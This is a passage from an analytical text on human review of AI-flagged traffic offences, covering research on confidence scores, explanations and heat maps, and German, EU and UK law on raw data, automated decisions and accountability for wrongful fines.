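In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose whether to keep it or use a model's instead. Half of them also saw how often the model was right about similar people, for example 8 times out of 10. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate, so the experiment tested confidence scores under good conditions.

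Workers who saw the model's confidence scores relied on it more when the score was above 80%, while workers who didn't see them relied on it about equally whatever the score. The first group used the scores sensibly, but their final answers were no more accurate than the second group's.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for the model and the workers. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and their predictions were no better than the model's even where its score was low. Traffic reviewers may well face the same problem, because glare that lowers the model's score also hides the object from them. A low score would be more useful if the reviewer could then check information the model had not used, such as a picture from another angle. The researchers tried a weak version of this by withholding one fact, marital status,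 from the model and telling the workers they had done so. This did not significantly change how often the workers relied on the model.

More recent studies have had mixed results. *AI, Take the Wheel*, which studied people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference. The same paper cites medical research in which AI assistance improved diagnosis more when it included confidence scores. An earlier experiment described in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that the score on each answer had little effect on trust, while the model's overall accuracy, both as stated and as people experienced it, mattered more. A reviewer might therefore benefit more from a notice that only 5 in 100 flags at this site are real than from a confidence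 score beside each picture.

People can also learn to correct bad scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with an AI whose confidence was too high, too low or reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. They became more accurate over repeated trials in every condition. Perfect calibration may therefore matter less than engineers assume, as long as the errors stay the same long enough for people to learn them. Traffic reviewers would find this harder because the errors can change with the weather or a software update, and reviewers often don't find out whether the driver was guilty.

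A high score may also remove doubt that the reviewer ought to keep. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) studied how people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI displays. This can help someone whose confidence was too high or too low. But when the AI acted as an equal partner, people whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy tended to reach worse joint decisions (a correlation of −0.43). A Dutch officer who can't quite make out a phone should discard the picture under the rule "when in doubt, throw it out". If a score of 0.97 makes the officer feel certain, the driver loses the benefit of that doubt even though the officer has seen nothing new.

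*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a 2022 study with a contrary result, in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. The exaggeration may have helped because people were ignoring good advice. But an authority that used exaggerated scores to accuse drivers would be misleading its own reviewers, and false flags would also appear more certain than they should.

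### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy, and they would have done better still by accepting every answer.

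The researchers therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. In all, 1,626 people either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score did better than either, at 89%. With an added explanation, which highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer, accuracy was 88%, a difference that chance could explain.

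The average combines opposite effects. With the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In a sample of comments the researchers analysed, 5% described doing so, while 9% described using the highlighting to skim the text. A traffic reviewer in a hurry could similarly look only at the coloured part of a picture and miss the phone holder beside it.

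Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the words that supported the opposite answer. In their pilot study, these highlights seemed to make people less willing to accept wrong advice. In the main study, an "adaptive" version added them only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They may have doubted the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

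In the experiment, a person who rejected the AI's answer scored a point only if another answer was correct. A traffic reviewer, however, should reject a flag when there is good reason to doubt it, whether or not the driver was holding a phone. An aid that produces justified doubt could therefore protect innocent drivers even if it didn't raise accuracy in this kind of experiment, although more offenders would escape.

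The two opposite effects also wouldn't cancel out in most queues of traffic flags. The AI in the review tasks was right 84% of the time, but most of Queensland's flags are wrong. Suppose an explanation leads reviewers to confirm 95% of real offences instead of 90%, and 8% of false flags instead of 5%. It would then cause more errors than it prevents wherever false flags outnumber real offences by more than 5 to 3.

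| Queue of 1,000 flags | Extra offenders caught | Extra innocent drivers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real, 950 false | 2 or 3 | About 28 |
| 900 real, 100 false | 45 | 3 |

The same explanation would do far more harm in the first queue than in the second, so an authority has to test explanations at the stage where it plans to use them.

Later research mostly supports the main finding. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people doing a difficult task were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose after the explanation, although their accuracy did not. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

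What an explanation covers may matter more than whether one is given. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2023 study in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when explanations showed where and why it might fail. General explanations of its reasoning helped less. In driver monitoring, a note that glare half hides the suspected phone would tell the checker why the system might be wrong, while a list of reasons for suspecting a phone would be a general explanation.

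### How a heat map is made

For photographs, the best-known explanation is the saliency map, or heat map, which uses warm colours for the parts that most affected the model's score. One way to make one is occlusion, in which a program covers a small patch of the picture, runs the model again and records how far the score falls, then repeats this for every patch. If covering the driver's hand lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.35, the program colours that patch red. If covering the mirror lowers the score only to 0.91, the program colours that patch blue.

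Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues (2025) describe the main methods in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*. They work at the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's police agency, but the article gives their own views. They note that methods like occlusion work with any model but need a lot of computing. Testing 300 patches in each of the roughly 7,400 pictures that Queensland's first reviewers judge every day would take about 2.2 million runs of the model a day, nearly four times as many as the cameras need for their ordinary work. Producing maps only for the 370 pictures a day that reach the revenue office would take about 111,000 runs.

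Another method, back-propagation, takes less computation. It works backwards through the model's calculations to estimate how much each part of the picture contributed to the score. It requires the model's internal numbers, so an outside auditor could use it only if the manufacturer provided them.

The methods don't always agree. Zocholl and colleagues show maps from four methods, two of each type, for the same picture and the same model, and the maps differ clearly. They write that no theoretical solution is in sight, so people who use the maps either combine several or choose a favourite. A reviewer who saw only one map would not know that another method might have highlighted a different part of the picture. If a map highlights something meaningless, the fault may lie in the model, the mapping method, or both.

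A map can still reveal some mistakes. If the red patch lies over a windscreen wiper or a stripe of sunlight on the dashboard, the reviewer has good reason to distrust the flag. In an example from Zocholl and colleagues, a model classified a banana as a handgun, and the map shows which parts of the picture to investigate.

But a map shows only where the model found its evidence, not whether the evidence was good. If the driver is holding a wallet, the red patch will probably cover the wallet, just as it would cover a phone. A map of Tim Hanssen's picture would presumably have highlighted the hand at his ear, which an officer who already suspected a phone call could have taken as confirmation. Unless the reviewer can switch the colours off, they can also hide fine details the reviewer needs, such as the stitching on a wallet.

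Heat maps may be more useful to the people who build and test the software. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier research in which explanations showed that a model relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. This was a flaw in the model's general method, which its developers could fix. A camera company could compare the heat maps of hundreds of rejected flags and discover that a new model was reacting to one brand of phone holder. None of the experiments in this section tested whether a heat map helps someone judge a single photograph of a driver.

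### What police officers do with explanations

Police officers have more relevant experience than online workers and may be less willing to give up their own opinion. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this with 124 Dutch officers, who read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, an imaginary AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing offenders. Earlier interviews had shown which place most officers would favour. The system recommended that place to some officers and the other place to the rest. Some recommendations included a reason, such as that robbers often escape by motorway.

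Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Because many of them judged more than one case, the table covers 294 responses.

| Recommendation | Average trust without a reason | Average trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the usual police view | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the advice significantly more when it fitted the usual police view, and were more likely to follow advice they trusted. The reasons had no significant effect, although a larger study might find a small one. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias (favouring information that supports what they already think) than to automation bias.

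This is partly reassuring for drivers, since an officer who clearly sees a coffee cup probably won't call it a phone just because the software flagged it. But the officer is a weak safeguard when the software's mistake matches what experience has taught the officer to expect. A hand at the ear, like Hanssen's, could mislead both the software and the officer. The experiment could not measure how often officers caught errors, because neither escape route was correct.

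Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, came closer to measuring this. They asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience to choose where to send patrols. An imaginary AI system then made its own choice, with no explanation, a written one, a visual one, or both. Its choice was wrong in four of the eight rounds, according to answers the researchers had fixed in advance.

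No type of explanation helped either group to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Officers who received both kinds together reported more trust in the system, an average of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others. With only three officers for each type, that difference could easily be due to chance. The larger group had 45 people for each type, so its result on good and bad advice deserves more weight. Twelve participants in that group said they followed the AI when an explanation was hard to understand, because checking it was too much work.

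The written explanations were demanding, as each could contain a confidence percentage, the percentage contributed by each of three factors, a similar past case and advice about the weather. Police employees may want something much simpler. In *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) studied Dutch police staff who used software that sorts texts. The staff cared a great deal about whether an explanation was useful and easy to use, and less about whether it let them understand the model.

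Based on that study, Zocholl and colleagues recommend using ordinary language, few words and only one numerical measure, and testing whether staff interpret the explanation correctly. People can misread an explanation so badly that their decision contradicts both the explanation and the AI's answer. On a traffic screen, for example, "glare 80%" could mean that glare covers 80% of the object or that the software puts the chance of glare at 80%.

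Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues interviewed 12 crime investigators at one British agency for *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025). Several wanted a short summary of the reasons for each result, with a few key points they could check. One thought a confidence score beside the summary might increase trust, and preferred a tool that showed when a result was uncertain. The researchers suggest that the score could also be a phrase, from "remote chance" to "almost certain". Some investigators were also willing to explain why they had changed a result, so that the tool could be improved. A traffic reviewer could do this by choosing a reason for each rejection, such as "wallet" or "too blurred".

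These interviews show what might make a tool popular, but that may not help people catch errors. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, for example, participants rated explanations written by a person as more helpful than automatic ones, but were no more accurate with them. *AI, Take the Wheel* and the police experiments give little reason to expect one format to work everywhere. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), a book chapter that draws on research at the Dutch police's AI laboratory, describes explanation as one of several influences on whether an officer relies on AI appropriately. Ideally, an explanation gives the officer grounds to follow the advice, reject it or cross-check it. For a doubtful picture of phone use, cross-checking could mean looking at the next frame or asking a colleague who has not seen the first answer.

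Zocholl and colleagues point out that people wrongly flagged by a system have the most to gain from an explanation. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two experiments in which explanations made citizens trust police software more. But a driver who was holding a wallet should not trust the flag, and a persuasive letter could lead that driver to pay the fine instead of objecting. A better test of such letters than trust would be whether wrongly accused drivers object more often and guilty drivers less often.

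### Six reports on one picture

In a hypothetical infrared picture, a driver holds a dark, flat object at chest height. The object is a wallet, but the software has flagged the driver for phone use with a score of 0.91. Sunlight has washed out the lower half of the picture. The table compares six reports that the reviewer could receive with it.

| Report | What the reviewer sees | Evidence from the experiments above |
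|---|---|---|
| Bare score | "Phone: 0.91" | People follow high scores more often; effects on accuracy are mixed |
| Heat map | A red patch over the hand and object | Indirect: highlighted words did no better than a score alone |
| Pointer | A thin outline around the hand and object, without a label | None |
| Innocent alternatives | "Could this be a wallet, glasses case or battery pack?" | Indirect: showing evidence for a second answer reduced agreement with doubtful advice, but did not clearly raise accuracy |
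| Image quality note | "Glare hides the lower half of the object" | Indirect: explanations of where an AI may fail improved reliance in another task |
| Written reason | "The driver is holding a phone with a camera lens in one corner" | Indirect: short arguments written by people did no better than a score alone |

No experiment described here tested these on traffic photographs, so we can only guess how they would affect this reviewer. The bare score is probably the riskiest for the driver, because a reviewer who was unsure about the object learns nothing about it from the score but may feel more confident in calling it a phone. The heat map adds the object's location, which is already obvious in this picture, and its colours may cover the edge of the wallet.

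A thin outline has the same limits but hides less of the picture. It would help more when the picture is cluttered or the phone is in a mount like Anthony's. It also doesn't include an argument that the driver is guilty.

The list of alternatives gives the reviewer something to look for, such as a fold or a row of stitches. Reviewers would soon find a fixed list easy to ignore. The software could instead use earlier flags that drivers had successfully disputed to choose alternatives that resemble the object. Reviewers might then start to find innocent explanations for actual phones, so a test would also have to count the real offences they dismiss.

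The quality note addresses the main problem in this picture, which is that half of the object is invisible. It would work best with a rule for what to do next, such as rejecting the flag unless a recognisable part of a phone is visible. A separate program could measure glare from the share of pixels that are completely white, so that the note would not depend on the model that made the mistake.

A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and produces text, could write the last type of report. Its sentence would be a second opinion, not a record of why the camera's detector flagged the driver, because the detector is a different model. A good second opinion might identify the wallet. But it might also mention a camera lens that isn't there, and Zocholl and colleagues warn that explanations that sound correct can discourage people from checking them. If each sentence had to name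 a visible detail and mark its position, the reviewer could look for the lens and reject the flag if they couldn't find it.

An authority could compare all six reports by giving reviewers pictures from staged drives, where it knows what each driver was holding. Suppose that reviewers without a report wrongly confirm 10% of the pictures of innocent drivers, and that a good report would halve this. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, the test would need about 430 judgements of innocent drivers with the report and 430 without it. Testing six reports and a group without one would take about 3,000 judgements, or 100 from each of 30 reviewers. It would need somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The test would also need a similar number of judgements of real offences, because otherwise a report that made reviewers reject every picture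 would appear to eliminate errors.

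## The law on what must be disclosed and who is answerable

An accused driver may have a legal right to some of the evidence package, whether or not it would have helped the reviewer. German courts have argued about this right for years in speed-camera cases, where nobody can check the measured speed from a photograph alone. EU law also has rules on automated decisions, human checks and explanations, but it isn't always clear which apply to phone and parking cameras.

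### How German courts treat a speed camera

A German court hearing a speeding case usually doesn't examine how the camera measured the speed. It treats the camera as a "standardised measurement procedure", a technical method whose conditions and steps are fixed so that the same circumstances should produce the same result. The national metrology institute, PTB, tests each model. The court's judgment need only include the method, the speed and the tolerance (a few km/h that the authorities subtract to allow for error) if PTB has approved the model, the calibration is valid and the operator followed the manual. The operator must also have followed the manual in the tests before the session, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the German parliament's research service.

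Judges look further only if something specific suggests an error, so a driver who merely asserts that the camera was faulty won't succeed. But finding a specific error may require data that the authority holds and hasn't put in the case file.

The Federal Constitutional Court dealt with this problem in November 2020, in case 2 BvR 1616/18. According to a Bundestag reply to a petition, the camera's raw data existed, but the authority had not given them to the driver. The judges accepted the simplified procedure because traffic courts handle huge numbers of minor cases. They also held that a fair trial requires "equality of arms" between the authorities and the accused. A driver can therefore ask for information outside the case file and search it for errors, even if the trial judge sees no need for it.

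The same court restated the limits of this right in a later case (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023). The driver must specify the information requested, and it must be connected to the alleged offence in subject and time and recognisably relevant to the defence. Authorities and ordinary courts decide each request and can weigh it against other people's interests and the need to keep the courts working.

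Courts soon applied the 2020 decision. One ruling, in Gesetze Bayern's *Anspruch auf Einsichtnahme in Rohmessdaten bei Geschwindigkeitsmessungen* (2021), recognised that a driver could be entitled to the raw data of a single measurement if the authority had them. A decision by OLG Bremen, a higher regional court, describes what a local court told one authority to provide:

| The authority had to provide | The authority did not have to provide |
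|---|---|
| The camera's manual and the operator's training certificate | Data from the whole measurement series |
| The case file and the key to open it | A list of the camera's components |
| The version of the evaluation software | Raw data, which this model did not collect |
| The plan of the road signs, or the log of the variable signs | |
| If they existed, the statistics file, the site sketch and the order concerning the site | |

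The log of the variable signs is the kind of record that would have exposed the fault on England's motorways. A driver in Germany may be able to get this log, but only if they know it exists and ask for it.

### What an expert can test with raw data

A man received a €100 fine for driving 27 km/h over the speed limit in Friedrichsthal, in the German state of Saarland. The camera was a Traffistar S 350 from Jenoptik, which also runs Victoria's phone cameras. It sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure an approaching car's distance and angle repeatedly. Software then combines these individual readings, the raw data, into one speed. The camera didn't save the raw data, and an expert the man hired reported that the speed couldn't be independently checked.

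The state's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes (2019), heard three experts on whether the data would have helped. Alexander Ratschko of PTB thought they would not have. PTB had made 21,121 measurements with this model at its reference sites, and these confirmed that it stayed within the permitted error. He argued that only a reference site can show whether a measurement is accurate.

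Earlier software had saved the first and last readings, and experts used them to estimate the speed. PTB considered those estimates worthless because the two pulses can hit different parts of the car. For example, a car might approach at 72 km/h, covering 10 metres in half a second. If the first pulse hits the bumper and the last hits the windscreen, a metre further back, the car seems to have moved only 9 metres, which gives an estimate of 65 km/h. If the pulses hit in the opposite order, the estimate is 79 km/h. The camera avoids this error because it can make 100 or more speed measurements of each car and gives a result only if they are consistent.

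The other two experts wanted all the readings, not just two. Johannes Priester, an engineer, said he could then judge whether a result was plausible without knowing the manufacturer's secret algorithm. He would build his own model from many measurements by the same type of camera. In the example above, he might see a sudden one-metre jump where the laser moved from the bumper to the windscreen. Andreas Schütze, a professor of measurement technology, added that the readings could show whether the camera had discarded an unusual number of measurements or met a situation nobody considered during approval. Such a check can expose a gross error, but it won't necessarily give a more accurate speed than the camera's.

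PTB also sees little value in other records. *Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung*, a paper in its online archive, argues that neither the full series of measurements nor the number discarded can help to check an individual measurement, even if the camera discarded many. That is right if "check" means recalculating the speed, but a cluster of discarded measurements could still be a reason to ask whether something unusual was happening at the site. It could equally show that the camera's safeguards were working.

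German law also lets a driver have the camera retested. The Saarland judges found this inadequate, because a retest shows only whether the camera works now. A retest can't recreate the traffic and weather of the original measurement or reveal a brief fault.

The judges sided with the driver. They reasoned that nobody would let a laboratory destroy a blood or DNA sample straight after the analysis because such analyses are nearly always right. They accepted that speed-camera errors are extremely rare, but did not think this justified ruling out a defence in advance. If a driver objected to a measurement and the data needed to check it were missing, Saarland's courts could not convict on that measurement, even if the driver gave no detailed reasons.

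### The right to see only what exists

Courts in the other German states rejected this view. In 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take the case of a driver measured at 22 km/h over the limit by a different model, the Leivtec XV3, which had also stopped saving certain data after a software update. The court explained that the driver's right of access covered information the authority had, and that he had not shown why the state should also have to create or keep evidence for him.

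His lawyer told the court that tests done after the conviction had found measurement errors in this model, and that experts believed raw data would have revealed them sooner. If so, PTB's approval had not been enough to ensure accurate measurements. The judges still doubted how useful raw data would be to the defence, because technical experts disagreed.

The Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for criminal and traffic cases, settled the matter on 2 July 2026 in the case of a driver fined €250 for driving 35 km/h over the limit. According to auto motor und sport's *Grundsatzurteil zu Blitzern*, the court ruled that missing raw data alone don't make a measurement unusable or a trial unfair, even if the camera could have saved the data and the driver has no equally good way to check the speed. Drivers can still point to specific problems with the calibration, the operation or the result.

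Burhoff (2026), a lawyer and former judge, thinks the court answered the wrong question, as he explains in his blog post *OWi I*. In his view, the issue was whether a measurement has to remain checkable if courts are to accept it so easily, not whether the state must create new evidence. He still advises lawyers to stop raising the point, because the ruling has settled it in practice. Saarland's higher regional court applied the ruling within weeks.

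The ruling leaves little of the right to raw data. According to that same court's press release in *Verkehrsjurist* (2025), the legal magazine of the motoring club ACE, no speed camera approved in Germany saved raw data, as far as the court could tell when it referred the question. A manufacturer that saves less data therefore gives drivers less to challenge, and the courts have removed the main legal pressure to save more.

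Data can be hard to use even when they exist. In July 2026 the Saarland court decided that a defence lawyer was entitled to the measurement file and the access details, but not to the licensed program needed to read it. Haufe's *Kein Anspruch auf Auswertungssoftware für Geschwindigkeits-Messdatei* reports that the judges expected the lawyer to hire an expert who had the program, partly because copying it might infringe copyright. The expert could easily cost more than a small fine. In August, Thuringia's constitutional court required drivers to request such data early and to go to court if the authority refuses, according to Burhoff's *OWi I* post of October 2026. On 16 October, a local court in Cologne refused access to a whole measurement series, according to Burhoff's *OWi I* post of November 2026.

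Cameras that detect phone use are easier to check than speed cameras, because a person can look at the photograph again. The nearest equivalent to a speed camera's raw data is the full set of unprocessed photographs. Under the German reasoning, a driver in Tim Hanssen's position could ask for a neighbouring frame that might show an empty palm, provided the authority had kept it. If the system had deleted it, the driver would probably have no remedy. What the system saves therefore matters more than what the authority later discloses, and engineers usually decide what to save long before anyone is accused.

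### Decisions made only by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bans decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The main exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs personal data used by police and prosecutors, contains a similar ban. National law can lift it, but must at least give people the right to have a human intervene.

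Dutch parking charges are taxes, so they come under the GDPR. Police fines for using a phone while driving more likely come under the Law Enforcement Directive, which applies to criminal offences. EU law can treat a traffic offence as criminal even if national law calls it administrative, and the Court of Justice of the EU did so in a 2021 case about Latvian penalty points.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explained its reading of Article 22 to the minister in charge of taxes in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A fine that software sets on its own clearly has legal effects, but a decision to send a case for human checking normally does not, because it doesn't yet change the legal position of the person concerned. A flag is therefore lawful under Article 22 as long as a meaningful human check comes before the fine.

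Dutch law lets public bodies make some decisions automatically, but not decisions based on profiling, which is the automatic evaluation of personal aspects such as behaviour. The authority distinguishes applying a legal rule to an established fact from drawing an uncertain conclusion about a person. By that reasoning, searching a register for a parking payment is probably not profiling. Judging from a photograph whether someone is using a phone is closer to profiling, but no ruling described here settles whether it qualifies.

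Municipalities might therefore have some room to automate parking charges, but the authority attaches conditions that would make this difficult. The system must consider relevant information the public body already has, including information in the citizen's favour, or pass the case to a person. An open boot in the scan car's photographs seems to be such information. The authority also expects automated systems to check for signs that citizens have made mistakes to their own disadvantage. The advice concerns tax returns and benefits, but a driver who mistypes a number plate when paying for parking has made the same kind of mistake.

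### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and banks used this score to decide on loans. The company argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA and the banks could each hold the other responsible, and the applicant would have no protection from either.

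The same gap could exist between a camera company and the agency that issues fines. If officials almost always confirm what the software flags, a driver could argue that the flag was the real decision. That argument would be weak against a system like Queensland's, where the company's reviewers reject most flags, but stronger against a system whose only reviewer confirms 99% of them. However, that reviewer may confirm so many because the software is very accurate, so judging the argument also requires evidence of what happens when the software is wrong.

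In February 2025, the court ruled on a case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the credit company had applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could tell her how different data would have changed the result. If it considered part of the explanation a trade secret, it had to show that part to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

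For a phone flag, an explanation of this kind might be that the software found an object in the driver's right hand and would not have flagged a phone in a holder. That would help a driver whose phone was in a holder more than one who was holding a wallet, because the software would already have mistaken the wallet for a phone.

Drivers may not be entitled even to this. The GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision is clearest for fully automated decisions, and the directive's right of access doesn't mention that logic. So the driver's right to an explanation of the software is weaker if an officer makes a meaningful check. Lawmakers may have assumed that the officer could explain the decision, but an officer who knows only that the software flagged the picture can explain what it shows, not why the software flagged it.

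In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), legal experts examined explanations of automated credit decisions, found them hard to understand and thought they lacked information. The experts also discussed how the interests of a company giving an explanation can differ from those of the person receiving it. A credit decision involves more hidden factors than a photograph of a phone, so a traffic explanation might be easier to follow. But most drivers know less law than these experts, and an agency that wants its fine paid has a similar conflict of interest.

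### Are these cameras "high-risk"?

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and, among those it allows, imposes the strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Three of its articles are directly relevant to what a checker should receive.

| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 14 | The design must let people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and reject or override the result |
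| 26 | The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months |
| 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 would close part of the gap left by the GDPR, because it applies even if a human makes the final decision. But drivers can use it only if the camera is classed as high-risk, and the act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention phone detection or parking enforcement.

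Some entries on the list come close to covering cameras that detect phone use. The entry on AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations is a poor fit, because these cameras produce evidence rather than assess its reliability. Another entry covers profiling in the course of detecting or prosecuting criminal offences. A lawyer could argue that detecting phone use is profiling, since the software evaluates a driver's behaviour, but the entry seems aimed at systems that build up a picture of a person. The entry on road traffic covers safety components that help to run the traffic system, such as signal control, and a camera used only to issue fines doesn't help to run it.

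Phone cameras are therefore probably not high-risk, though this is open to dispute. The case for excluding parking scan cars is stronger because their charges are taxes and, according to the act's introduction, systems used in administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. Reading a number plate is not biometric, but remote biometric identification has its own entry, which would cover a camera that identified drivers by their faces.

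The list most clearly covers cameras that employers use to score their drivers, because it includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. A delivery van camera whose flags affect bonuses is one example. The warning systems required in new cars differ because they must not share their data and make no decisions about the driver's job.

These duties do not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it probably offers drivers little before December 2027. An authority could still adopt the standards voluntarily, and most of Article 14 would be sensible for a phone camera whatever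 its legal status.

### Britain allows more automation

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically in more situations, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

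The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. Police follow parallel rules. They can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then have a person reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

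In principle, this gives British police more freedom to automate. Prosecutors still have to prove the same things in court, and a driver who denies using a phone can still demand that proof. The bigger change may be in when a human intervenes. If that happens only when a driver asks, people who don't understand the letter or can't face a dispute will pay without anyone having looked at their picture.

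### When a human check is more than a formality

In its 2024 advice, the Dutch authority says a meaningful check requires a reviewer who can judge whether the system was right to select the case and who intervenes before the person suffers the consequences. An appeal after the fine is sent therefore can't turn an automated fine into a human decision. The reviewer must also know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision, and the organisation must be able to account for both so that the person can defend themselves in court.

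The Dutch phone-camera officers meet some of these conditions. They see the picture before the fine goes out and can reject it. It is less clear that they know enough about the software. They should know that it has mistaken windscreen wipers for phones and may flag an empty hand at the ear, so that they can check for such errors, but they don't need to understand every calculation in a neural network.

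Office staff who review parking charges find it harder to meet the test if they judge dozens of images a minute. But a reviewer with plenty of time would do no better without the fact that decides the case, which was missing in the English motorway cases. Either kind of review could satisfy a rule that "a person must approve every fine" without protecting the driver.

German courts demand comparable reasoning from judges who identify drivers from photographs. A judge in Neustadt convicted a man of speeding although the picture was so grainy that an expert could neither confirm that he was the driver nor say how likely it was. The man's lawyer thought the picture showed a woman. The judge wrote that the man was "clearly and intuitively" recognisable. On 25 June 2026 the higher regional court in Zweibrücken rejected that reasoning, according to DATEV's *Unscharfes Blitzerfoto*. A judge must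 name the visible features that make the identification possible and give more detailed reasons the worse the picture is.

No such rule seems to apply to the people who review phone pictures, and a full written judgment for every flag would be impractical. But the idea would still be useful here. An officer who had to name what was visible, such as the edge of a screen between two fingers, would find it harder to approve a picture on posture alone. The stated reason would also give the driver something specific to dispute.

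Planted test pictures can show whether a review is a formality. Suppose two reviewers each confirm 98% of their flags, and each also receives 50 planted pictures of innocent drivers. One rejects 48 of these and the other rejects 5. Only the first is providing a meaningful check, but their ordinary confirmation rates are the same.

### Who could answer for a wrong fine

Several people and organisations contribute to a wrong fine, and each controls something different.

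| Who | What they control | A failure they could answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The judgement of one picture | Confirming a phone that isn't visible |
| Agency | Staffing, time, settings and the evidence reviewers see | Leaving a known source of error uncorrected for years |
| Vendor | The software and what the camera records | Releasing an update that causes new false flags |
| Lawmaker | The offence, the approval rules and who must prove what | Letting courts rely on a measurement that nobody can check |

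The reviewer is the easiest person to identify but often has the least control. Someone who approves a picture after two seconds may be careless, or may be working at the speed the agency demands. The law usually protects individual officials from claims by the public. In Germany, for example, the state normally pays for harm caused by an official's breach of duty, and can recover the money from the official only if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent. The official can still be disciplined or retrained.

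The agency is the most natural party to hold responsible, because it issues the fine and chose the process. It can cancel the fine, repay the money and search for other drivers affected by the same error. Compensation for anything more is harder to obtain, because EU data protection law lets people claim damages for a breach, including for distress, only if they prove that the breach harmed them. Few people would sue over an afternoon spent contesting a parking charge. So if nobody counts the successful objections, the agency loses little by repeating the mistake.

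Vendors are even less directly answerable to drivers. The EU's new product liability directive covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026, but only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A wrongful fine is a purely financial loss, so the directive would not normally help the driver. The agency can instead hold the vendor to its contract. Queensland's contract includes an accuracy standard, and an agency could also require the vendor to pay for every fine withdrawn because of a software fault. That might give the vendor a reason to blame the reviewers, so the contract would need a way to establish the cause of each error.

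Some errors begin with lawmakers, who rarely pay compensation. In the 2023 German case, the Federal Prosecutor General argued that if the existing checks on speed cameras were inadequate, choosing a better form of documentation was mainly parliament's job. That is reasonable, because judges can't easily design a data format. But parliament has little reason to act while the courts keep accepting the measurements.

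### Elish's crumple zone and Green's objection

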